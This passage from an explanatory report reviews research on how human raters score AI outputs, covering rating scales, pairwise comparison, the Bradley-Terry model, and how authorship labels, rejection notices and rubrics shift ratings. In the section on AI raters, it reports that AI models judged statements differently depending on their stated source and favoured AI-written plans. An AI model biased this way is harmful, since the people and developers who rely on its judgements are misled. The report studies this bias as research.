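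Researchers can correct for how strict each rater is by subtracting the rater's average from their scores, provided that all raters saw outputs of similar quality. They may also have to adjust for spread, because a rater who uses the whole scale influences the average across raters more than one who gives only 3s and 4s, even if both perceive the same differences between outputs.

### What the points mean

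Raters also need to know how good or bad outputs can be. In a study of judgement unrelated to AI, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate an invented applicant's potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw only one of four possible exam results. Some students knew nothing about other people's results. Others knew the average (1,250), and a third group knew the worst and best results (1,100 and 1,400). These were the average ratings:

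| What students knew | Result of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about other results | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no information about the average or range did not rate any two of the four exam results significantly differently. Students who knew the average rated results above it differently from results below it, but did not reliably distinguish 1,300 from 1,400. Only students who knew the worst and best results gave all four significantly different ratings. Every group used the same 0-to-10 scale, so a shortage of scale points can't explain why the first group's ratings didn't differ significantly.

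A rater reading her first AI-written research plan is in a similar position to the students who knew nothing. Showing her one very weak plan and one very strong plan first might help, although her task is harder because she has no exam result to measure the plan's quality. Hsee and colleagues argue that the same difference seems smaller when the known range is wider. If the weak example is absurdly bad, raters may therefore place every serious plan near the top of the scale.

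Written descriptions can also give the points on a scale a meaning outside the rater's own experience. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating the demands of a task, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge it takes, rather than the quality of an output. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a description and three example tasks for every level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

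The researchers asked whether people can distinguish these levels, and tested it indirectly through agreement. Five of them rated 900 tasks, with three people rating each task independently. Their measure of agreement was

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

where s² is now the variance of the raters' scores for one task, and σ² is the variance they would produce by choosing levels at random. With six levels, σ² is 35/12, or about 2.9. Agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the 18 scales; researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

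An average of 0.83 implies that s² was about 0.5, so two raters typically differed by about one level. People could probably tell a 1 from a 4, but one person's 3 and another's 4 may well describe equally demanding tasks. With that much disagreement, even a continuous scale would reduce the number of raters needed by only about a sixth. Zhou and colleagues say that raters find it hard to go beyond five levels with a single rubric, but did not test a finer scale.

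This test somewhat favors the scales because the raters belonged to the team that wrote them. Hired raters would probably agree less. Raters who gave every task a 3 would also get a perfect r_WG of 1, a risk the researchers reduced by including at least three tasks from each level. When they discussed their disagreements, they found that some raters had misunderstood terms or lacked the knowledge to judge a task, and that a few could not explain their own scores.

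### Scores, comparisons and rankings

Instead of scoring each output alone, a rater can choose the better of two (pairwise comparison), put a whole set in order, or pick the best and the worst of a small set. For 20 outputs, the formats compare as follows:

| Format | What it measures | Work for 20 outputs | Ties and strength of preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single scores | The level of each output, as the rater uses the scale | 20 scores | Equal scores are ties; the gap between scores indicates strength |
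| Pairwise comparison | Which of two outputs is better | 190 choices to cover every pair | Needs a "tie" option; shows strength only if raters also say how much better |
| Ranking | The order of the whole set | One ranking, which implies 190 choices | Can allow ties; shows no strength |
| Best-worst choice, in sets of four | The top and bottom of each set | 5 sets to show each output once; more for a full order | Usually no ties; shows no strength within a set |

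A best-worst choice is efficient because picking the best and worst of four outputs settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. A rater can hardly keep 20 long research plans in mind at once, so ranking them takes more effort than the table suggests. Pairwise comparison requires a lot of reading when outputs are long. If a new rater judges each of the 190 pairs, the raters together have to read 380 plans, counting repeats.

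Whether raters can declare a tie also affects the results. With a "tie" option, raters who see no difference don't have to guess or choose the more polished output, but raters can also use it to avoid a difficult comparison.

Avoiding bins gives pairwise comparison only a small advantage. With the earlier plans, whose qualities were 6.2 and 6.8, a rater who directly compares her two impressions picks the better plan 66% of the time if the noise stays the same. Five-point scores would pick it 62% of the time if a coin toss settled ties. A larger advantage would have to come from removing differences in how raters use the scale, or from raters noticing more when they see two outputs together.

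### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts pairwise choices into a strength θ for each output. The probability that a rater prefers output i to output j is

P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Suppose plan P beats plan Q in 75 of 100 comparisons (odds of 3 to 1), and plan Q beats plan R in 60 of 100 (odds of 1.5 to 1). P's lead over Q is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and Q's lead over R is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41. Adding the leads is the same as multiplying the odds, so the model predicts that P will beat R with odds of 4.5 to 1, or 82% of the time. It can predict this without any direct comparisons of P and R, so researchers don't have to compare every pair.

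The prediction could fail. If P turned out to beat R only half the time, raters might be judging different pairs on different qualities, and one number for each plan could not describe their preferences. (An extension by Davidson adds a probability of a tie, which is highest when two outputs are equally strong.)

The probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so adding 5 to every θ leaves them unchanged. The model can therefore rank three plans without showing whether any of them is worth running.

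### When the same people use both formats

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most direct comparisons of numerical ratings and pairwise judgments. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert judged one of three kinds of painting. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

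The researchers converted each expert's scores and choices into rankings and measured agreement among experts with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Experts agreed more when making comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of aspect and kind of painting, and the difference tended to be larger for more subjective aspects, such as artistic conception. This is weak evidence that comparisons might also improve agreement on research plans and advice, which also lack clear criteria.

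Detection is harder to measure with paintings. The closest test used paintings that experts had sorted, through discussion, into high, medium and low quality groups. Rankings from comparisons correctly separated three paintings, one from each group, 92% of the time, compared with 86% for rankings from scores. Because the groups reflect expert opinion, the test still partly measures agreement.

Comparisons gave better results than scores, but there were 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 scores. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. Some of that advantage may still come from having only five possible scores. An expert who gives 50 paintings whole-number scores from 1 to 5 has to use each score ten times on average, which produces many ties, while the method that converts comparisons into a ranking can separate those paintings.

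Scores were still useful for linking the rankings to the 1-to-5 scale. The researchers did this with reference paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. When they left these paintings out, the average difference between the results of two methods for converting choices into scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 points.

There is less evidence for AI outputs. Zhao and colleagues cite a machine translation study by Song and colleagues, in which people agreed more when they judged translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each one separately. They also cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues that ratings and rankings from the same people disagree on a substantial share of items. If someone scores one output higher than another but prefers the other in a direct comparison, at least one of those judgments is wrong. Neither finding shows which format is more often right,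 and neither concerns long research plans.

High agreement on comparisons can also mean that the pairs were easy. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people chose which of two captions better matched its image. Raters agreed with each other 95% of the time, and the majority always matched the reference order, but in many pairs the captions were far apart in quality. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people scoring two AI replies agreed more when an AI rater's scores for those replies were further apart. A format that works well on easy pairs may do little to help raters choose between two plans that are close in quality or whose difference is hard to see.

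### Seeing outputs side by side

Comparing options can also change which qualities influence a rater. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes that people who judge an option alone rely on the qualities that are easy to judge that way, even if other qualities matter more. When they see two options together, they can see differences in the hard-to-judge qualities and give those qualities more weight. This can reverse their preference.

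Hsee tested this by asking 202 students how much they would pay for CD changers, machines that hold and play several discs. One had a sound distortion of 0.003% and held 5 discs. The other had a distortion of 0.01% and held 20. All the students knew that less distortion meant better sound, but most had no idea whether 0.01% was a lot. Some therefore also learned that most machines ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These were the average prices:

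| What students knew and saw | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No range, both machines | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one machine | $212 | $256 |
| Range, both machines | $222 | $186 |
| Range, one machine | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw one machine offered more for the one that held more discs, while students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound. With the range, students offered more for the machine with better sound whether they saw one machine or both. Knowing the range therefore had much the same effect as comparing the machines. For long AI outputs, a good description of weak and strong work might provide some of the same benefit without doubling the reading.

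An option can even lose when it contains everything the other one has and more. For Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, students priced a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces, or a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. Students who saw one set offered $32.69 for the smaller and $23.25 for the larger. Students who saw both offered $29.70 and $32.03. Single scores may likewise punish a long answer for a few obvious slips, even if it contains all the good points of a shorter answer and several more. (A false claim can do more harm than a broken saucer, though, so the lower score may sometimes be right.)

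People in these experiments knew whether more or less of each quality was better. A rater who sees the two tutoring plans side by side may notice that plan A compares the lowest scorers with one another, while plan B compares them with their classmates. If she doesn't know why that matters, seeing the difference won't lead her to prefer plan A. But she probably believes that more statistics are better, and seeing the plans together makes it obvious that plan B has more, which could strengthen her preference for plan B even though it is the worse plan.

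Comparison can also magnify trivial differences, because a Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently raters prefer one plan, and they can be very consistent about something that hardly matters. Suppose two plans are identical except for a spelling mistake in one title, and 90 of 100 raters choose the plan without the mistake. Its lead is the natural logarithm of 90/10, or about 2.2. If another plan has a fatal flaw that few raters understand, and 55 of 100 choose the sound alternative, the sound plan's lead is only about 0.2.

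The better format depends partly on what the ratings are for. Hsee argues that judging options together usually tracks their objective quality better, but that judging them separately may better predict how people will experience them. In his example, a critic reads two versions of a novel and recommends one, but readers, who will see only the published version, would have enjoyed the other more. People who ask an AI system for advice also usually see one answer, so single scores may better predict their satisfaction. A developer who wants to know which advice is better would usually learn more from a comparison, especially if raters can call a tie and say how much the difference matters.

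## How labels and prior expectations shift ratings

Raters often have some idea of how good an output will be before they read it. They may know which laboratory's system wrote a research plan, or that an earlier rater rejected it. These expectations can lead them to score the same plan differently.

### Labels that carry evidence

Suppose the rater learns that a panel of statisticians reviewed the last hundred plans from the system behind plan A and approved 80 of them. She now has good reason to expect plan A to be sound. A frame carries evidence if it would change a well-informed person's estimate of the output's quality before they read it. The usual example is information that the author is reliable.

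Some frames carry no evidence. "Statisticians approved 80 of this system's last 100 plans" and "statisticians rejected 20 of this system's last 100 plans" describe the same record. A rater who scores a plan higher after the first sentence than after the second has made a mistake, because she learned the same thing either way. (Real life is a bit messier. Someone who chooses to mention the rejections may be hinting at a problem, and the hint is evidence.)

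Whether a framing effect is an error depends on how informative the label is and how much the rater can learn from the output itself.

The evidence a label provides can also go out of date. "Written by an AI system" is informative about an essay's quality only if AI-written essays are better or worse, on average, than the other essays the rater might be reading. A rater who formed her opinion of AI writing from a much weaker system may be relying on a belief that is no longer true.

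### How much weight an expectation deserves

Suppose the rater expects a plan to have a certain quality, and the true qualities of such plans vary around that figure with a standard deviation of t. Reading the plan gives her an impression equal to its true quality plus noise with a standard deviation of s. If she wants her score to be as close as possible to the true quality, she should use

rating = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation, with w = t² / (t² + s²)

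where "evidence" is her impression from reading. The formula for w comes from minimising her expected squared error. For any weight w, that error is w²s² + (1 − w)²t², because the noise in her reading counts with weight w and the error in her expectation with weight 1 − w. The sum is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)t², which gives the formula.

Suppose t = 1, a label raises her expectation from 5 to 6, and her reading of the plan suggests a 7. If the plan is easy to judge, with s² = 0.25, then w is 0.8 and the label moves her rating by 0.2, from 6.6 to 6.8. If the plan is hard to judge, with s² = 4, then w is 0.2 and the label moves her rating by 0.8, from 5.4 to 6.2. The label has four times the effect on the hard plan, although she is equally sensible in both cases. The rule therefore predicts stronger framing effects on hard-to-assess outputs.

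In practice, how much a rater relies on a label depends on how noisy she thinks her own reading is. A rater who has never heard of regression to the mean may find plan B perfectly clear, so she will trust her own impression when she shouldn't and may dismiss a label that warns of a flaw.

A label can also change t. If a rater learns from it that a system's plans are all similar in quality, t falls and her expectation deserves more weight. With s = 1, cutting t from 1 to 0.5 raises the weight on her expectation from 0.5 to 0.8.

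The weight that one rater sensibly gives a label can be too large for a panel. If nine raters have independent noise, again with t = 1 and s² = 4, the label moves each score, and therefore the average, by 0.8. But the average of nine impressions has a noise variance of only 4/9, so someone who had all nine would let the label move the estimate by just 0.31. Averaging the scores gives the label far too much weight because each rater used it to compensate for noise that averaging already reduces. It would be better to collect impressions without the label and add its evidence once, after averaging.

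### Telling reasonable weighting from bias

If a label carries no evidence about quality, any consistent shift it causes in ratings is bias. If it does carry evidence, researchers need outputs of known quality to check whether raters gave the label the right weight. When they do, outputs with the same rating should be equally good on average, whatever their labels. Suppose that among plans rated 7, those labeled as coming from a famous laboratory have an average true quality of 6.4, while the rest average 7.1. Raters then gave the laboratory too much credit. If its plans were better on average than others with the same rating, raters gave it too little.

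Testing whether raters are right to trust a label in ordinary life requires true labels. The usual test for a framing effect shows raters the same output under two labels, so at least one label is false. The labels then lack their usual relationship to quality, and the test can't show whether trusting them would be justified.

Even when it is reasonable for raters to give weight to a label, a developer comparing two systems may not want them to. The developer already knows which system wrote each plan and wants to learn only what raters can see in the text. If the ratings also reflect the raters' opinions of the two systems, the developer may count those opinions twice.

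### Reviewers who learn of an earlier rejection

In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) tested how peer reviewers respond to a label that carries at least some evidence of quality, the news that another conference had rejected the paper. The 133 participants were novice reviewers, mostly master's and junior doctoral students at leading American universities. Each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers as if for ICML, a major conference, and believed the exercise was a tryout for its reviewing team. Every paper opened with a short author checklist. For a random half of the reviewers, the checklist also listed a 2019 rejection from NeurIPS, another major conference.

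Reviewers who saw this notice gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, their scores were 0.46 points lower for quality, 0.44 for clarity, 0.36 for significance and 0.21 for originality, though the difference for originality could be chance. Their reported confidence was almost the same with and without the notice, but it may be a poor measure here because the reviewers were applying for a reviewing job and had reasons not to report very high or very low confidence.

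A rough calculation suggests that the 0.78-point drop was too large. Suppose the earlier conference accepted the best 20% of submissions, and that quality follows a normal distribution. The rejected papers would then average only 0.35 standard deviations below the average submission, because they make up most of the submissions. The true gap is probably smaller, since real conferences make mistakes and authors often revise after a rejection. A reviewer who ignored the paper and scored only by the notice could justify the drop only if the standard deviation of quality across submissions were at least 2.2 points. A reviewer who also used what she read would need an even wider spread. The bottom of the confidence interval is easier to defend. With t and s both at 1.4 points, for example, a drop of about 0.24 points would be reasonable.

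Nobody knows how good the 19 papers were, so we can't tell which group of reviewers was more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest that the notice may have acted as an anchor, or that reviewers may have deferred to more experienced colleagues or looked harder for faults. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. Senior reviewers might react differently.

### Labels of AI authorship

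An early experiment found that AI labels lowered ratings. For *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) collected 407 short essays and stories. Some people wrote alone, some had ChatGPT polish their draft, and others let ChatGPT write the first draft. Then 786 raters scored six articles each from one to five stars, and about half of them learned how the articles were written. This information significantly lowered ratings of AI-drafted essays and stories and of AI-edited stories, but not of AI-edited essays.

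Disclosure also made raters disagree more about AI-drafted essays and AI-edited stories. The weighting rule may explain this. Raters who don't know the source may have similar, vague expectations, while raters who know that ChatGPT wrote a draft bring very different opinions of ChatGPT.

The lower scores may partly reflect how much credit raters thought the writer deserved. Raters also decided whether to shortlist each writer for a bonus, and Li and colleagues suggest that raters may have given less credit for work that took less effort. A rater can reasonably think that an AI-drafted essay is well written and that its author deserves a smaller reward, but a single star rating doesn't separate these opinions.

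More recent experiments have swapped the labels on identical texts. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of them and asked 556 people which version better matched each style. People chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels reversed.

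The gap of 13.7 percentage points between the last two figures measures the effect of swapping both labels at once. It may overstate the effect of the words "human" and "AI", because the human label named a celebrated author, Queneau. Haverals and Martin found much the same effect with more balanced labels, but they tested those labels only on AI raters.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by people and by an AI model, some of it labelled with the wrong source. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 for overall quality, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. But AI-written advice scored 4.05 and human-written advice 3.46, whatever the label. If the two effects simply add up, correct labels would cut the AI model's lead by about half, to about 0.28 points.

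People also rated the advice lower on emotional empathy when it had an AI label (3.08 against 3.41). This difference is harder to call an error, because "empathy" could mean that somebody felt something for the person asking, which makes the source part of what people are rating. If it means only that the text sounds warm, the label should matter much less.

Some experiments found no clear label effect. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers of short fiction gave average ratings of 4.72 to stories labeled as human-written, 4.52 to those labeled as AI-written and 4.37 to those with no label, but the differences were not statistically significant. Judging from the reported statistics, the study had about 250 readers, or some 85 per group, so it could easily have missed an effect like the one on advice.

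*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about public policy moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Authorship labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the messages were, or whether they intended to share them. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Perhaps people judged the arguments on their own terms, or perhaps they didn't expect AI-written arguments to be worse and so had no reason to rate them lower.

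A label may also change people's opinion of the source without changing their opinion of the output. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who learned that advice came from an AI system thought the source was less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

### Research summaries with and without disclosure

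Disclosure can even be associated with higher ratings. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with relevant training to rate abstracts of machine-learning papers. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, one edited by a fairly small AI model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. Some readers knew which version they were rating, while others had to guess.

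Readers identified 35 of 98 abstracts correctly (36%), hardly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among the three versions. They called only 10 abstracts fully AI-written, although 33 were.

Readers who knew the source gave higher average ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Version | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source known | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
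| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

When readers later saw all three versions of an abstract together, those told the source of each version chose the AI-edited one 55% of the time. Readers who weren't told the sources didn't choose any version significantly more often than the others. These readers worked in a field where most people use AI tools, and may well have expected an edited abstract to be the best.

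One problem is that readers in the comparison group had to guess at AI involvement, and their comments show them looking for signs of it. This may have made them more suspicious and lowered their ratings, in which case the table partly shows the effect of suspicion. The significance tests also compare each average with the neutral point of the scale, not with the other group.

Readers' ratings were also related to their beliefs about the source, though the evidence is thin. Abstracts they took to be human-written scored 0.78 for conciseness and 0.53 for clarity, while those they took to be AI-written scored 0.56 and 0.59. Again, the tests compare each figure with zero, and the averages for supposedly AI-written abstracts rest on those 10 guesses. Akpinar and colleagues also acknowledge that readers may have inferred the source from the quality. A reader who finds an abstract wordy, for example,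 may conclude that an AI model wrote it.

### Source labels on AI raters

AI raters respond to source labels too. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four AI models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics under ten source descriptions, producing 192,000 judgements. Without a source, average agreement was generally above 90%. It fell for all four models when the source was "a person from China", by 6.18 percentage points for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner. That model rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwanese independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should not hold such a view. The experiment measured agreement rather than judgements of quality, and it included no human raters.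 Haverals and Martin compared human and AI raters directly and found that swapping labels moved the AI raters' choices by 34.3 percentage points, two and a half times as much as the human raters' choices.

### Do labels matter more on hard outputs?

A direct test of the weighting rule would put the same labels on easy and hard outputs of the same kind, and measure how noisy raters' impressions of each are. Comparisons between the labelling experiments above are rougher and provide little evidence about the rule, because fiction, policy messages and advice differ in much more than difficulty. Haverals and Martin do cite social psychology research that found people rely more on source cues when content is complex or ambiguous, as the rule predicts.

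Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful, and they give the prediction little support. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that clarity is easier to judge than trustworthiness. If so, knowing the source should have moved clarity ratings less. But averaged over the three versions, it raised clarity ratings by 0.38 points and trust ratings by about a third of a point. In the peer-review experiment, news of a rejection lowered clarity scores about twice as much as originality scores, although a novice can probably judge clarity more easily.

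Li and colleagues found that disclosure lowered ratings of AI-drafted essays by 0.32 stars among raters who were confident in their own writing and by 0.23 stars among less confident raters. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, but the difference is, if anything, the opposite of what we would expect if confident writers were also better judges of writing and therefore less affected by disclosure.

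These results don't refute the rule, because the size of a framing effect also depends on how much the label changes raters' expectations. A rejection may suggest bad writing more strongly than it suggests a stale idea, and confident writers may think less of ChatGPT. An experiment would have to ask raters what they expect under each label before they read anything, because a large shift in ratings could otherwise come from a strong expectation or from a weak reading of the output.

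### Raters who guess the source

Blind rating removes the label, but raters can still guess. How much of a label's effect survives depends on how good the guesses are. Suppose raters give an extra L points to anything they believe a person wrote. If they recognise a share h of human-written outputs and a share a of AI-written ones, human-written outputs keep an average advantage of

L × (h + a − 1)

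With random guessing, h + a is 1 and the advantage disappears. With perfect guessing, blinding achieves nothing.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared research plans written by people and by AI systems. For each of eight projects, one researcher and three AI systems wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. The team gave all 32 plans the same format and had ChatGPT correct the grammar of the human-written ones. Four senior reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, then guessed whether each plan was by a person or an AI system and scored it on four criteria.

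The reviewers recognised 72% of the human-written plans and 79% of the AI-written ones. If they trusted their guesses as much as a label, the formula implies that about half of any label effect would remain (0.72 + 0.79 − 1 = 0.51). They probably trusted their guesses less than that, and they had reason to. Three quarters of the plans were AI-written, so about five of the roughly eleven plans that a typical reviewer took to be human were written by AI.

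Raters differ in how well they can guess whether AI wrote a text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. At those rates, about a fifth of a label effect would remain even with the labels hidden. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts did about as well as chance on news-style articles, while experts were highly accurate. The raters who know AI systems best may therefore be the hardest to keep unaware of a text's source.

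Liu and colleagues' reviewers gave the human-written plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI-written plans 3.51. Two AI raters recognised every plan's source and scored the AI-written plans about one point higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers did not share the AI raters' bias towards AI-written plans. The reviewers' averages show no such preference, but they can't establish that the reviewers were unbiased, because nobody knows the plans' true quality. If the AI-written plans were really a little better and the reviewers marked down whatever looked AI-written, the averages could still be nearly equal.

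Comparing the plans' scores by guessed source wouldn't show whether the guesses affected the scores, because the reviewers' clues to the source were often clues to quality as well. They took unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods as signs of AI, and specific citations and a feasible scope as signs of a person. A reviewer could mark down a plan for its unrealistic timeline and guess "AI" for the same reason.

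There is good evidence that people infer a work's source from how much they like it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named their favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to credit a picture to a human artist if it was their favourite, after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. The link was about as strong for AI-made pictures. In a second dataset, 230 people rated each of ten poems on a seven-point scale before guessing who wrote it. Each extra point in the rating went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of guessing "human".

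The order of the questions doesn't fully establish the direction of influence, since a reader may suspect an AI author from the first line. But *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Readers found the AI-written text in a pair easier to read about 70% of the time, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. This mistaken assumption made them less likely to suspect the AI-written texts.

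Wrongly guessing that an AI wrote something doesn't always seem to affect how people rate it. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), raters took human-written image descriptions to be AI-written 42% of the time, and the researchers saw no sign that this biased the scores. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) found that blind reviewers' decisions on research abstracts did not depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the first draft, although people had edited every abstract before the reviewers saw it.

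Researchers could test whether guessing that AI wrote a plan changes its score by varying how AI-like the plan looks while keeping its substance the same. For example, they could present the same steps, methods and dates in a uniform five-phase template and in looser first-person prose. If only the raters who thought AI wrote the template version scored it lower, the guess would be the likely cause. Lower scores from all raters would suggest that they dislike the template itself.

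## Whether criteria and scales protect raters from framing

Hiding an output's source only partly protects raters from framing, because they can often guess the source. Clear criteria might help even when raters know it. The usual argument is that framing affects ratings most when the standard is vague. A rater who has to score a plan for "quality" must first decide what quality means, and her opinion of the author can influence that decision. She has much less to decide if she is asked whether the plan includes a comparison group.

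If vague criteria make a rater's reading noisier, the weighting rule likewise predicts that clear criteria will shrink a label's effect but not remove it. In the earlier example of a plan that was hard to judge, a label moved the rater's rating by 0.8 points. If clear criteria halved the noise in her reading, the same label should move her rating by 0.5 points.

### Teachers grading one story on two scales

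A large test of the idea comes from American schools. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, asked 1,549 teachers to grade a brief handwritten story about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The boy mentions his brother, whom a random half of the teachers saw named as Dashawn and the other half as Connor. The names signalled a Black or a white author. (Strictly speaking, this changes one word of the content, but the word has no bearing on how well the boy writes.)

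The teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of what to look for. On the next screen, the same teachers rated it again with a four-point rubric that ran from "fails to recount an event" to "provides a well-elaborated recount of an event". They could not go back and change the first rating. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn gives these results:

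| Scale and cut-off | "Connor" version | "Dashawn" version | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-level scale: at grade level or above | about 35% | about 30% | 4.7 points |
| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail, or better | about 37% | about 37% | about 0 |

The rubric may not have removed the bias. The gap was significant on the vague scale and not on the rubric, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ. About 775 teachers saw each version, so a rough calculation from the percentages gives each gap a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. The true gap on the rubric could therefore be about as large as the gap Quinn found on the vague scale.

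The relevant test compares the two gaps directly. Because the same teachers used both scales, some of the noise cancels out, and more of it cancels the more strongly their ratings on the two scales correlate. By the same rough calculation, the difference between the gaps would be statistically significant only if that correlation were above about 0.5, which is plausible when one person rates one short story twice in a few minutes. Quinn's *Education Next* article reports neither the correlation nor a direct test.

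Even if the gaps differ, the rubric's wording may not be the reason. Quinn says he can't rule out that the number of points mattered, since one scale had seven and the other four. Teachers also always used the rubric second. This could have worked against the rubric, since a teacher who had just called the boy below grade level might want to stay consistent, or helped it, since every teacher had already thought about the story.

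The two scales also require different judgments. To decide whether a story is "at grade level", a teacher has to imagine what other second graders write, and her expectations about the author can easily affect which children she imagines. With the rubric, she can check on the page whether the boy recounts an event with some detail. The rubric may therefore have reduced the gap by replacing a hard question with an easy one. That would help with grading short stories but be less useful for research plans, where the important question is often the hard one.

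Quinn also examined whether some groups of teachers were more biased than others. On the vague scale, the gap was about 8 points among white teachers and 7 among women, but he found no clear gap among teachers of colour or men. With the rubric, the estimates were small and non-significant in every group. The Hechinger Report notes that the sample was less white and less female than the teachers in American elementary schools, so the average gap among those teachers might be larger than 4.7 points. But these comparisons were exploratory, and measures of the teachers' racial attitudes did not predict who was biased on either scale, although one would expect them to.

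### A scale without a perfect ten

The number of points on a scale may affect ratings even when the criteria stay the same. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) studied a North American university that had changed its student ratings of teaching from a ten-point to a six-point scale. In the most male-dominated fields, men had received higher ratings than women on the ten-point scale, but the gap largely closed after the change.

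Other things at the university could have changed at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment. Everyone read the same lecture transcript, but the researchers randomly varied whether the lecturer was described as a man or a woman and whether readers rated the lecture out of ten or six. Again, the lecturer's gender made more difference on the ten-point scale. This design is stronger than Quinn's in one respect, because each person was randomly assigned to use only one of the scales.

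Rivera and Tilcsik's explanation is that a perfect 10 suggests brilliance, a quality that stereotypes associate with men, whereas a 6 out of 6 suggests only that the teaching was very good. Readers' own words about the lecturer still reflected the stereotype, so the shorter scale may have left their beliefs unchanged and only given them fewer ways to express the bias. If so, the bias could reappear in written comments or in a direct choice between two lecturers.

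Reibel (2022) cites this work in *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance* to support the general claim that narrowing a scale can reduce bias. If the explanation is right, that claim is too broad. Cutting a scale from ten points to six wouldn't help much if the top point were labelled "brilliant", and a ten-point scale might be harmless if a 10 meant "meets every requirement".

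### Expectations that survive a rubric

Reibel's own experiment shows how much framing can still affect raters who have a rubric. He gave 219 white educators the same essay, written by a real student for an advanced English course, and named the student as either Jake or Jamal. Some educators saw only the name, while others also read a positive or negative profile of the student's earlier performance. They all used a rubric from an Illinois high school to give a mastery score from 1 to 4 and yes-or-no judgements of the thesis, the evidence and the essay's sophistication.

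The name made no significant difference. Jake's average mastery score was 2.65 and Jamal's was 2.60. The profile mattered much more:

| What educators read about the student | Average mastery score |
| --- | --- |
| Negative profile | 2.43 |
| Name only | 2.52 |
| Positive profile | 2.93 |

The positive and negative profiles produced scores half a point apart, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Most of this gap came from the positive profile, because essays with the negative profile scored only slightly lower than those with the name alone. A student's earlier work is some evidence about the next essay, so a small shift might be sensible under the weighting rule. But a grade for an essay should describe that essay, and a student with a poor record would find this an unconvincing reason for a lower grade.

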